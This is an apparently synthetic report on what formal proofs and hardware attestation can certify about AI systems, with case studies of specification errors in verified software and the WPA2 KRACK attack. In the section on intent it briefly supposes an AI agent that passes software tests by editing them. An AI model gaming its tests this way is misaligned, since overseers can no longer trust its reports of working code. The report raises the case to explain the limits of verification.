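# Certified computation and certified intent in AI accountability

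## What a proof or an attestation certifies

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written description of what it must do, with a computer checking the proof. In attestation, a technique from hardware security, a chip signs a statement of which program it ran. Both produce evidence that an outsider can check without trusting whoever built or runs the system, so both come up in discussions of how to hold developers of artificial intelligence (AI) accountable. A developer could attest, for instance, that a safety test ran on the model it sells. Such certificates concern a computation, but the people who rely on an AI system mostly want to know whether it does what they want, and how far anyone can certify that is an open question.

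The *specification* is a precise written statement of what a system must do and what its writers assume about the system's surroundings. The program is the *implementation*. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith 1985), a talk to a congress of physicians on accidental nuclear war, illustrates the difference with a milk delivery route. The specification requires one delivery to each store by the shortest total route. The program has to give the route itself, with directions such as "go four blocks north, turn right, and stop at the grocery on the corner." Many different programs can satisfy the same specification because it fixes the result but not how to achieve it.

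A formal proof that a program satisfies its specification is a long chain of small logical steps. A *proof checker* is a program that checks each step against fixed rules of inference. Finding the proof can take months of skilled work, but checking it is mechanical, and the result does not depend on who or what found the proof.

### The guarantee is a conditional

Write P for the program, S for the specification and A for the assumptions under which the proof goes through. The proof checker confirms a statement of this form:

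> If A holds, then P satisfies S.

A might include the assumptions that the processor executes instructions as its manual describes, that inputs stay within a stated range, and that no other program overwrites P's memory. Even bold early claims for verification depended on such assumptions. The University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?* reproduces a passage by C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field. He wrote that people could rely greatly on a program's results once they had established that the program, its compiler (the software that translates source text into machine code) and the hardware were correct. He added that the electronics might still fail.

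"P does what people wanted" does not follow from the conditional alone. It needs two more claims:

- A is true of the actual machine and of the place where P runs.
- S captures the intent, so that anything satisfying S does what the people relying on it want.

The claim about A is empirical, and engineers support it by measurement and experience, as they would any claim about a physical thing. The claim about S is odder because it connects a text with people's wishes, which may not be written down anywhere. Any difference between the text and those wishes is a *specification gap*.

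A certificate's *trusted computing base* is everything that must be correct for its claim to hold. *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, an unpublished draft (McCarthy, 1989), describes how the parts can fail. The machine may malfunction, its manual may describe it incorrectly, the compiler may mistranslate the program, and the proof checker may be faulty. The formal specification may also not match what the customer wanted.

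Engineers can shorten this list. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) describes proofs about compiled machine code instead of source text. These remove the compiler from the trusted base but still rely on models of the processor and the operating system's processes. Engineers can also verify an item on the list, but the new proof brings its own checker and assumptions, and a sceptic can ask who verifies the verifier. McCarthy answered that a checker is a single program with many users, so it is worth a great deal of human scrutiny, and that its bugs are unlikely to be exactly the kind that make it overconfident about itself. This seems a good answer for checkers, but it does not carry over to specifications, because nearly every program needs a new one.

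### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose a team wants a program that sorts a list of numbers. Their specification requires that, for every input list x, the output list y is in ascending order, meaning that yᵢ ≤ yⱼ whenever i < j. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list contains no pair of elements that could be out of order. The proof is a line or two long, and the proof checker correctly accepts it. The compiler and the processor are also working correctly.

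Smith's example was a program that factors a number C into A and B. The specification requires only that A × B = C. For 14, the user expects 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14. The programmer then adds that neither factor may be 1, and a new version returns −1 and −14. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, described the extreme case to a mailing list on system safety. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program can be proved to meet it in one step.

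The sorting specification needs a second condition, that y is a rearrangement of x, with each value occurring exactly as many times in both. The empty-list program then fails on every input except the empty list, and a program that drops duplicates fails on every input that contains them. For plain numbers, the two conditions fully determine the output, because a list of numbers has only one ascending arrangement.

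The specification still leaves a good deal out. It sets no limit on running time or memory. A program that tries one rearrangement after another until it finds one in order satisfies both conditions, but a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 77 years. Under some proof methods the program need not finish, because the theorem covers only the runs that end. If the routine sorts customer records by surname, two customers called Jones may come out in either order, which matters to a team that had already sorted the records by date and expected ties to keep that order. The specification also does not prohibit the routine from sending a copy of the list to a third party.

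The team could write down every one of these conditions. "Records with equal keys keep their original order" is a single extra condition, and a bound on running time is a theorem about the number of comparisons, given a model of how long each step takes. But the proof can't show that the list of conditions is complete, because the checker compares P only with S, not with what anyone intended. People find omissions when the routine surprises them in use, or when they try to prove something further that depends on it. For example, trying to verify a program that looks up values in the sorted list would immediately expose the empty-list specification, since that proof needs the values to be there. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, recommends this method after reviewing specification errors in real verified software.

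### Certificates that a program ran

An attestation is evidence that a particular program ran on a particular kind of machine. The chip holds a private signing key that its manufacturer vouches for. When a program loads into a protected region of memory, the chip computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. The chip then signs the fingerprint together with a fresh random number from the person requesting the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. That person verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program they expected. If the program adds fingerprints of its inputs and outputs to the signed statement, the attestation covers those too. An attestation's trusted computing base includes the chip, its built-in software and the manufacturer's care with its keys.

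A zero-knowledge proof can support a similar conclusion using cryptography instead of a trusted chip. The operator of an AI model first publishes a *commitment* c, a short value that fixes the model's weights w (the numbers that training produced) so that the operator cannot later swap them unnoticed. For an input x and an output y, the operator then proves that there are weights w which match c and for which the stated program f gives f(w, x) = y. Whoever checks the proof learns that this statement is true and nothing else about w. An operator has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted, provided that the cryptographic assumptions hold and that engineers have correctly translated f into the equations the proof system uses. This translation takes considerable work for a large model.

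An attestation or a zero-knowledge proof can certify that a program ran and returned a given output, but neither involves a specification of what the program ought to achieve. If the empty-list program runs on the list 3, 1, 2, both can truthfully confirm that it returned an empty list. A correctness proof covers every run of P but is no evidence that P is the program running on somebody's server. If a correctness proof shows that the program with a given fingerprint satisfies S, and an attestation shows that this program produced a particular output, then the output satisfies S, subject to the assumptions behind both. Combining them adds no evidence that S captures the intent.

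### Two senses of intent

The only intentions involved in a sorting routine are people's, but people also speak of what an AI agent intends. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps by running programs, editing files or sending messages. To avoid confusion, this report uses *intent* for what the people who rely on a system want it to do, and *aims* for what the agent itself pursues. *Alignment* is the degree to which the agent's aims and conduct match the intent of the people it serves or affects.

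An agent's aim can differ from what people want, and an agent with the right aim can still fail to achieve it. Suppose a team asks an agent to repair software that fails its tests. The team wants working software, but if training rewarded the agent for passing tests, it may aim to pass them instead, and may do so by editing the tests. An agent that does aim to produce working software may still break it through incompetence. Evidence about an agent's aims is therefore not enough to show that it will do what people want, and certifying a limit on its conduct provides no evidence about its aims. A proof about aims would also need a definition of "aim" precise enough for a proof checker to use.

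The people involved in a system can also intend different things. Smith imagined a chain of requests in which the people want peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defence, and the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. Several steps later, a technician is ordered to write a program that responds to the difference between a two-volt and a four-volt signal on a certain wire. Smith asked whose intent matters if being correct means doing what was intended. A proof about the technician's program covers only the last step, from that order to the program.

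### The dispute over program verification

Computer scientists and philosophers argued over much of this between 1979 and 1989, well before anyone proposed certificates for AI systems. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) opened the debate with an attack on program verification, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem after colleagues have listened to the proof, rephrased it, generalised it and used the result elsewhere, rather than by checking formal steps. Published proofs are often wrong, and the flaw in one supposed proof of the four-colour theorem went unnoticed for eleven years. Verifications of programs, they argued, are so long and dull that nobody will ever read them, so no such community of readers can form around them, and a programmer must either believe them blindly or not at all.

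Replies appeared within six months in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a collection of letters in Communications of the ACM. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected that a theorem either follows from its axioms or does not, and that a vote cannot decide which. W. D. Maurer, who taught verification at George Washington University, pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, yet people trust the compiler.

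Proof checkers now read the proofs, which supports Lamport and Maurer on that point. De Millo and Lipton still defended their position in *Too Much Debate?*, a 2010 exchange in Communications of the ACM. They noted that there were still no human proofs of real systems, and asked where the formal specifications were for Windows 7 and thousands of iPhone apps. Moshe Vardi, the journal's editor, had called their paper misguided in hindsight and pointed to the Turing Awards that verification work had since won. Both observations can be true, because machines took over the proofs but nobody wrote specifications for most large everyday systems.

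The argument about social processes still has some force when applied to specifications. Keles recalls that when researchers described the seL4 operating-system kernel or the CompCert compiler as verified, others assumed they had proved something nontrivial. That confidence came from peer review and from later projects built on these systems. He guesses that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far beyond what the research community can examine. He proposes saying which properties of a system are verified instead of calling the whole system verified.

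De Millo and colleagues also made a second objection, almost in passing, that has lasted better than their main one. The requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so the transition between them must be informal. Maurer agreed. He wrote that verification researchers had once overlooked this point, but for at least two years had distinguished program correctness (whether the program satisfies its specification) from specification correctness (whether the specification is what the users wanted). He said of specification correctness that "we have no way of proving what users want." He expected the remaining bugs in verified programs to resemble a trade union's work-to-rule, in which everyone obeys every instruction to the letter. For example, a payment system might send out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had told it not to.

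Other correspondents in Communications of the ACM went further. Joshua Turner, of an insurance company, argued that a machine-readable specification is itself a program, about as long and as open to mistakes as the one it specifies, so a verifier can show only that two encodings agree. This is too strong for sorting, where two short conditions can specify a routine of any length, but much closer to the truth for the French national railway's payroll, which De Millo and colleagues reported had more than 3,000 pay rates. Richard Hill, of a market-research firm, thought specification errors were much more expensive than other errors. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations in which enhancements for users took 40 percent of maintenance time, while emergency fixes and routine debugging took 17 percent. The survey is weaker evidence than Hill suggested, because an enhancement can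 reflect a new request as easily as an old one that was misstated.

De Millo and colleagues held that agreement between a program and its specification is meaningful only if people derived the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, programmers change either the program or the specification to match the other. Smith similarly wrote that people who try to prove the two compatible nearly always end up adjusting both until they agree. He thought "proof of correctness" was a misleading name for the result and proposed "relative consistency" instead.

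Smith's larger concern was the claim about A. On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith argued that a program works on a model of the world and that its specification is written in terms of the same model, so a proof can show that the program meets the specification but not that the model fits the world. Even if someone had written a formal specification for the 1960 system and proved the program correct, there is no reason to think that the specification would have accounted for the moon.

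The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that deductive proof applies to algorithms, which are logical structures, but not to programs, which are causal models of those structures. On this view, a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform was impossible even in theory. Ten computer scientists protested in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), published in Communications of the ACM, that he had attacked a straw man, since verification researchers did not promise an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had promised something very like it. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive.

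Put that way, little separates Fetzer from his critics, as the logician Jon Barwise showed in a commentary that September. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* argues that all applied mathematics, including that used for bridges and satellite orbits, yields conditionals, theorems that hold of the world if the model fits it, and that there is usually no way to prove the "if" part. For computers the fit is better than usual, because people built the machines and understand them. Barwise saw the greater danger in the computer's surroundings, since a full proof that a computer system is correct would need a model of its environment and its users, including what they believe and how fast they can use a mouse. He thought modelling the computer or the solar system was easy by comparison, so Fetzer had attacked the best-supported part of A.

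McCarthy's draft of the same month distinguishes two kinds of specification, which can be illustrated with a program that directs landings at an airport. The first kind relates the program's inputs, outputs and stored data. For example, the program clears an aeroplane to land only after receiving a report that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. The second kind is that the aeroplanes land safely. That depends on sensors, radio links, pilots obeying instructions and all aircraft using the system, so it becomes a mathematical question only within a theory of all those things. Given such a theory, one can try to prove that meeting the first specification ensures the second. The assumptions then have to be written down where others can dispute them, although the theory would still have omitted Smith's moon.

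Lawrence Paulson, a verification researcher and one of Fetzer's original critics, returned to the dispute decades later in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). He wrote that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks that proof makes testing unnecessary. Paulson had asked a colleague, Gerwin Klein, what was left to test in the seL4 kernel, whose functions are all verified. Klein's list included code that the proof assumes is correct, kernel configurations that the proof does not cover, and performance. It also included tests of the verified code itself, to confirm that the kernel's interface is what its designers intended.

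## Three verified distributed systems and their sixteen bugs

Klein's list covers a single kernel. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three other verified systems, all distributed, and found sixteen (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages over a network. Often each computer holds a copy of the same data, so that the service survives when one crashes. A *protocol* (a set of rules for exchanging messages) keeps the copies in agreement. These protocols are very hard to implement because messages may arrive late, twice or not at all.

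### The systems and the search

IronFleet, from Microsoft Research, and Verdi are both designed to make a group of servers behave like a single one. The intended guarantee is *linearizability*, which roughly means that clients get answers one server could have given by handling requests one at a time. Chapar is a store in which clients save and look up values by name. It is designed for *causal consistency*, a weaker guarantee under which a client that sees an effect can also see its cause. All three systems are research prototypes, ranging from 20,000 to 54,000 lines.

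Each system has a verified core and a *shim layer*, unverified code that connects the core to the network and the disk. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and documentation, worked out what the verified parts assumed about everything else, and tested whether the assumptions held. They built a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious operating-system errors. They also checked whether bugs from one system, or from well-known unverified systems, occurred in the others. The sixteen bugs fell as follows:

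| System | Specification | Verification tools | Shim layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 |

None of the bugs was in the verified protocols, but some were in the shim layers. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers sent updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. In one test, a client stored a first value and then "Request" under the same name. A second client read "Request" and stored "Reply" under another name. The network then delivered the first update again and the server applied it again, so a third client saw "Reply" but not "Request". The developers answered that causal consistency holds if the communication properties in their model hold. They were right about the theorem, but UDP does not satisfy its assumption about the network.

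Verdi saved a snapshot of its data every 1,000 events, but it truncated the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. Verdi also crashed in a function that came from the verified code itself, whose proof did not cover memory use. The function lists the entries that a lagging server has missed, calling itself once per entry, and it ran out of memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

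Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang. People replicate servers largely to keep a service running, but neither Verdi's nor Chapar's developers set out to prove that a server keeps responding. IronFleet's developers did prove properties of that kind, and they also verified their code down to the bytes of the packets, which left much less room for shim bugs.

### Two errors in specifications

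A client that receives no reply sends its request again, so a server can receive the same request several times. If the request is to add one to a counter, the server should do so only once. IronFleet's code skipped duplicates, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this behaviour, and the altered program still passed verification.

The IronFleet developers confirmed the omission but did not consider it a bug. They said they knew about it, that they did not take linearizability to include executing each request exactly once, and that the application running on top could remove duplicates. They added a comment to the source code to make the omission clear.

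Whether the omission was an error depends on whose intent counts. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a specification bug as a disconnect between what a developer intended and what the developer wrote. By that standard IronFleet had no bug here, since its developers knew what they had left out. Fonseca and colleagues looked instead to applications, which generally rely on a library of this type for exactly-once execution and can return wrong results without it. Their standard seems better for a library, because the people harmed by an omission are mostly not the people who wrote the specification. Under their standard, documentation can also repair some of the damage, because programmers who read the new comment know that they must handle duplicates themselves.

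In *IronFleet* (2015), Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues had warned that users must read the specification, because the proof does not check whether it is right. They kept it short so that a sceptic could study it. But they also wrote that their guarantee "tells us exactly how the distributed system will behave at all times", which a reader could easily take to cover requests being executed twice. Even Fonseca and colleagues, who were looking for faults in the specification, did not find the omission obvious at first. The missing property would not have been hard to state: if every request carries its own number, no number may occur twice in the list of executed requests.

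Chapar's specification bug was a simple mistake. Its developers also verified client programs, using a *model checker*, a tool that explores the possible sequences of events in a program. In one example, a client uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". A second client reads the post and, if it finds "Uploaded", reads the photo. Causal consistency requires the photo to be there, so the program should then have asserted that the photo was not empty. Instead it asserted that the *post* was not empty, which was always true at that point because the program had already found "Uploaded" in it. The assertion would have passed even if the photo was missing. The developers accepted the correction, which replaced one variable name with another.

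Neither specification bug made a running server misbehave. The danger was that someone could later introduce a fault and the verification would still succeed.

### A crashed prover reported as success

IronFleet's developers wrote it in Dafny, a language in which specifications sit beside the code and an automatic prover, Z3, tries to prove that the two agree. A build tool called NuBuild ran Dafny on each file and searched the output for a summary line giving the number of errors. NuBuild looked for a message that the prover had died only if it found no summary line. When Z3 crashed, Dafny printed both, and the summary line reported zero errors because Dafny counted only errors that the prover had found. NuBuild therefore reported success and built the program, even when the program asserted "false".

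A second bug triggered this one. The IronFleet distribution combined a 64-bit copy of the Z3 prover with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 could not start. Users saw no warning, and the build took about as long as usual. Reversing the order of the two searches fixed NuBuild. In the third tool bug, Dafny similarly reported that files had been verified if a user interrupted verification on Linux or macOS.

The NuBuild and interruption bugs were of the overconfident kind that McCarthy had thought unlikely in a proof checker, although both were in the software around the prover. A project's own build script gets far less scrutiny than a widely used checker. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes checkers that AI agents built for the output of untrusted solvers, makes the same point: "a verified checker that prints the wrong verdict is unverified." A simple precaution, which Fonseca and colleagues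 adopted, is to give the tools a program that should fail and confirm that it does.

### Breaking the program on purpose

Deliberately damaging a program can also test its specification. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that randomly alters conditions, blocks updates to data or removes statements, then runs the verifier. If the damaged program still verifies, the specification may not require whatever the damage removed. They applied the tool to three IronFleet functions, where it needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to find changes that disabled duplicate removal and still passed verification. The search can be slow because IronFleet describes its protocol separately from its code, and a change to one usually fails verification without a matching change to the other. The researchers also knew where to look, which a developer looking for an unknown omission would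 not.

Fonseca and colleagues' other method was to prove a lemma about the specification itself. They combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter running on top of it, and proved that a single request to the counter could leave it at any value. Because this is wrong for a counter, the result reveals the omission to people who would not have spotted it in the original text. They recommend that someone other than the specification's author write such tests. The method does not check the topmost specification, which here is the counter's.

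*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) automates deliberate breakage for Dafny programs in general. It makes 40 types of small change, many of them modelled on mistakes that programmers had later corrected. From 794 programs it produced 118,458 altered versions, or *mutants*, of which 30,459 still verified. Most of these survivors are not evidence of a bad specification, because some changes do not affect what a program does and others fall in parts that have no specification of their own. Amaral and colleagues spent eight hours examining 284 survivors by hand. They found that 157 behaved exactly like the original program and 77 pointed to real weaknesses, and they could not classify the other 50.

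The 77 came from only five weak specifications, four of them in programs that a language model had written. One program was supposed to return the elements shared by two arrays. Its specification required every element of the result to be in both arrays, but did not require every shared element to be in the result. A program that always returned an empty list would therefore have passed verification, as with the faulty sorting specification. Another program, which inserted a value into a search tree, had to return a valid tree, but the tree did not have to contain the new value.

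Goldweber and colleagues altered the specification instead of the program. Their tool, IronSpec, makes small changes to a specification, discards those that only weaken it, and checks whether the original program satisfies each remaining version. If it does, the program does something that its original specification does not require, and a person has to decide whether that behaviour matters. This approach leaves fewer versions to check, since specifications are usually shorter than programs, and the tool can often determine which of two specifications is stronger.

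IronSpec also includes a simple automatic check for outputs that the specification leaves unconstrained, and a method for writing small proofs that act as tests. For the faulty sorting specification, a tester might try to prove that it rejects the output 42, 500 for the input 42, 1, 500. When that fails, the tester proves that the specification accepts this output, which confirms the bug. With these methods, Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification bugs across six real verified systems, and the systems' developers confirmed all ten. In one of these systems, Amazon's encryption toolkit, an encryption routine that returned a single zero byte for every message would have passed verification. Amazon's actual routine appeared to be correct.

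These tools are useful because the program is a second record of what its developers wanted. If the developers forgot a requirement in both the program and the specification, no mutant will reveal it. De Millo and colleagues argued that agreement between a program and its specification means little unless people derived them independently, and that argument also applies to these tests.

### Amazon's C library and the CompCert compiler

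Similar errors turned up in actively maintained industrial code. Amazon's engineers had written 169 small proofs about aws-c-common, a C library that supports many of the company's security libraries. Most proofs cover a single function for all inputs up to some size, and Amazon reran them whenever the code changed. Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year adapting the proofs to other verification tools, as they report in *Verifying Verified Code* (2021).

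Priya and colleagues found several errors in the specifications. In one proof, someone had written "and" instead of "or", which produced a condition that could never be true, so the assertions behind it never ran. Amazon's coverage report, which lists the lines that a proof exercises, showed this, but people seem to have missed it. The error was at least two years old. In another case, the definition of a valid buffer referred to the length of its contents instead of its capacity. When the researchers reported this, Amazon reviewed all its proofs of this type and fixed numerous other problems.

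A third proof concerned a function that multiplies two numbers and reports an error if the result is too large to store. The proof mistakenly tested whether their *sum* was too large. It passed because, to save computing time, one number had been restricted to zero or the largest possible value, and the wrong test gives no false alarm for those two values. Amazon then replaced the test with the verification tool's overflow check. But when engineers compile the library for that tool, the multiplication function calls the same check. The corrected proof therefore compares the check with itself and covers none of the code that the library actually runs.

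Priya and colleagues reported no new bugs in the library's own code, although their appendix describes one function that breaks a rule of C. The function is supposed to test whether a block of memory contains only zeros, but it can return false even when the block does. They did not know whether this affected production software. The original proofs did not cover the function because Amazon substituted a different version during verification.

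In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined where known bugs in CompCert and two offshoots occurred. None were in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, where unverified code expands the compiler's internal instructions and prints them as text for another program to turn into machine code. For example, one offshoot printed the instruction "and" instead of "nand", the opposite operation. Programs rarely use "nand", so the developers didn't notice the mistake until they compiled randomly generated programs.

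Other CompCert bugs resembled IronFleet's omission. The specification lists which registers (the processor's small internal stores) each instruction overwrites, and for several processors the lists were incomplete. This apparently did no harm, because the compiler kept no lasting values in the missing registers. But if a developer had added a common optimisation that relied on those registers, all the proofs would still have gone through and the compiler would have produced incorrect code. Monniaux and Boulmé observe that academics devote much attention to removing logical axioms and to the program that converts proofs into runnable code, neither of which had caused any of the bugs. They think that checking the model of the processor against real hardware would do more for reliability.

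### What the proofs kept out

A verified part can fail in a way that its proof was meant to exclude only if there is a mistake in the program and another in the specification or the tools that happens to hide it. Fonseca and colleagues think this helps explain why they found no protocol bugs, even though they searched for them specifically and knew what such bugs look like in other systems. One team's search can't prove that there are none, but CompCert has a similar record over a longer period. Monniaux and Boulmé say it has many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers, although ordinary compilers also have many more users to report them.

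For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues collected a year of confirmed bug reports from four unverified distributed systems. All four had protocol bugs, twelve altogether. The researchers caution against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are large products with many features and users, while the verified ones are prototypes. But the twelve bugs suggest that the proofs prevented a type of error that experienced teams still make. Protocol bugs made up only twelve of the 555 reports. Data storage accounted for 230 and management tools for 160, and most of the features involved had no counterpart in the three verified systems.

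## The Wi-Fi handshake that was proved secure and then attacked

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, but a proof about a protocol can leave out a property that its users need. The best-known example is WPA2, which protected most Wi-Fi networks for many years. Researchers proved its central exchange of messages secure in 2005, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could read the traffic.

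### What the 2005 proof covered

A laptop that joins a protected network already shares a secret with the network's access point (at home, the router). The secret usually comes from the Wi-Fi password. The two devices exchange four messages, the *four-way handshake*, to agree on a fresh *session key* for encrypting their traffic. In the first two messages, each device sends the other a new random number, and both compute the session key from these numbers and the shared secret. When the laptop receives message 3, it *installs* the key, meaning it starts encrypting with it, and confirms this in message 4. Message 3 also carries a *group key*, which the access point uses to encrypt messages addressed to every device on the network.

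*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proves that the session key stays secret and that each device correctly identifies the one it is communicating with, even if an attacker can alter and replay messages. The paper proves results about the protocol's parts separately, then uses *composition theorems* to combine them into a proof about the whole protocol. Folk wisdom in computer security held that this did not work, according to *Protocol Composition Logic (PCL)*, the Stanford Security Lab's project page for the logic used in the proof. The same project had found serious vulnerabilities in the Wi-Fi standard, and the standards body adopted its fixes.

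The handshake proof did not cover the encryption of ordinary traffic. Jakob Jonsson had published a separate security proof for WPA2's main encryption method in 2002.

### An attack that leaves the theorems true

For each packet, a device combines the session key with a *packet counter* to produce a string of bits called a keystream. It then combines the keystream k with the message m by "exclusive or" (⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The counter goes up by one with every packet, so each packet gets its own keystream. If the counter ever returns to an earlier value under the same key, two messages share a keystream, which then cancels out:

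> (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

An eavesdropper who knows or can guess one of the messages can compute the other.

Radio messages sometimes get lost, so an access point resends message 3 if it doesn't receive message 4. Under the standard, a laptop that received message 3 twice installed the same key twice, and each installation reset the packet counter to its starting value. An attacker could cause this by blocking message 4.

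The attacker never learns the session key, and each device is still talking to the right partner, so the theorems about the session key remain true of a network under attack. But users want the key to be secret only to keep their traffic secret, and that depends on both the handshake and the encryption. Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, told a security conference that "the combination was not proven secure", although each part had its own proof.

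Because the flaw was in the standard, a device with a machine-checked proof that it followed the standard exactly would have been vulnerable. Windows and Apple's iOS were not vulnerable to the main attack at the time because they rejected the repeated message. Many Linux and Android devices were much more vulnerable because they replaced the session key with a string of zeros when they installed it a second time. Even then, the key negotiated in the handshake stayed secret, but the device was no longer using it.

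The 2005 proof is weaker for the group key. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) point out in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2* that He and colleagues modelled only one counter, the group key's, and stated that it always increases. That is false of devices that follow the standard. The proof also left out the properties of the encryption and treated each exchange as a straight sequence of messages, without the loop back to message 3. Any one of these simplifications was enough to hide the attack. Yet He and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the proof held for "a variety of failure recovery strategies". One such strategy is resending a lost message, which the attack depends on. The session key does stay secret when messages are resent, but a reader could easily have thought they were claiming more.

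### Two repairs to the proof

Two later analyses used Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about security protocols. The user describes a protocol as a set of rules and states a property that the protocol should have. Tamarin assumes that the attacker controls the whole network and looks for a sequence of steps that violates the property. If the search finishes, it produces either such a sequence or a proof that none exists.

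*Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* (2020) models handshakes that have the flaw and checks them against the security properties that the Wi-Fi standard requires. The vulnerable handshakes violate none of them. The paper concludes that the standard's list is insufficient and proposes one more property, which the vulnerable handshakes do violate. Enforcing that property stopped the attacks. A manufacturer could therefore have met every requirement on the old list and still sold a device whose traffic a neighbour could read.

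Cremers and colleagues kept the familiar properties, secrecy and authentication, and changed the assumptions. In the conditional "if A holds, then P satisfies S", they corrected A, whereas the other team added to S. Models of this kind have traditionally treated encryption as perfect, so that nobody can learn anything without the key. Their model adds a rule that the attacker gets the key if a device ever encrypts two different messages with the same key and counter value. Real attackers usually gain less, but a proof that holds against this stronger attacker also holds against them. With this rule, the model shows that the 2017 attack violates key secrecy.

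Cremers and colleagues built the first model detailed enough to show the attack. It includes both handshakes, the encryption, and a sleep mode in which a device saves power by ignoring some group traffic. They proved secrecy and authentication for a protocol with two repairs that Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested: a device must not reset the counter of a key that is currently installed, and it must delete the group key before it goes to sleep. The proof took about 70 lemmas, which Tamarin checked in around two hours, mostly automatically. Nearly all of that time went on two lemmas stating that the laptop and the access point never reuse a counter value.

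This result also depends on assumptions, such as that a connection never runs a four-way handshake and a group-key handshake at the same time, which is how Cremers and colleagues interpret the standard. It does not cover errors in particular products, such as the Kr00k flaw, in which some Wi-Fi chips kept transmitting after a device had disconnected. Cremers and colleagues found no way for an attacker to make a laptop reinstall a group key under the patched protocol, but they left a proof that this is impossible for future work.

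### Whether a systematic method would have found the flaw

Once the attack was public, anyone could write down the missing property:

> No device encrypts two different messages with the same key and the same counter value.

Cryptographers had long known that the encryption proofs depended on the packet counter never going back, but nobody had proved that the handshake would maintain this condition. Chapar's unmet assumption about its network was a similar failure. These failures suggest listing what each proof assumes, then proving that some other part of the system makes each assumption true. For WPA2, that would have required examining everything that resets the counter, and installing a key is the obvious place to start.

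People disagree about how hard it would have been to examine the two components together. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that nobody had done so because it is "just plain hard". He wrote that the number of cases grows exponentially as a protocol gains parts, and he thought that people were near the limit of what they could check without machines. A reader replied under the post that combining the proofs is not hard and does not cause exponential growth. The reader added that someone would have found the bug if the standards body had required a proof before approving the protocol.

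Work by Cremers and colleagues partly supports each side. They found that showing counters are never reused was clearly the most complicated part of proving that the session key stays secret, and they suspect that WPA2's interacting counters had deterred other researchers. But the reader needed only a failed proof, which is much easier to get than a finished one. The attack is a few messages long, and a model that includes the counter and a repeated message 3 should expose it. Vanhoef found it without a model, when he was rereading some Wi-Fi code while finishing another paper and wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice.

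*Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) reports that users of a common Linux Wi-Fi program had already noticed it installing an all-zero key after a repeated message 3. They took this for a harmless bug because they did not realise that an attacker could cause the repetition. A tool like Tamarin would have helped, since it assumes a hostile network.

It is less clear that the method would have caught everything. The official repair to the standard failed within a year. By combining ordinary group-key messages with those of the sleep mode, Vanhoef and Piessens got a device to install a new group key and then reinstall an older one. A rule against reinstalling the key currently in use does not exclude this. Neither does the property stated above, because a laptop never encrypts anything with the group key. The harm is that the laptop accepts old group messages a second time. To exclude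 the attack, someone has to think of a further property, just as easy to state, that no device accepts the same packet twice.

Someone also has to decide what to put in the model. The Wi-Fi standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, and a feature for saving battery power does not look like a security matter. Cremers and colleagues included it after the 2018 attacks had shown that it affected security. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* has a similar limit, because it tests a list of properties against known attacks. Checking assumptions between proofs would probably have exposed the 2017 attack, but the later ones depended on a feature that a team in 2005 would have had little reason to model.

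### The reply from verification researchers

Vanhoef and Piessens concluded that specifications may be too imprecise to guarantee security, that real products may not match the models, and that a formal proof may make people complacent. Researchers at Galois, a company that specialises in verification, responded in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*. They accepted much of the criticism but denied that the attack had invalidated the proofs, which did not cover the behaviour in question and were never intended to.

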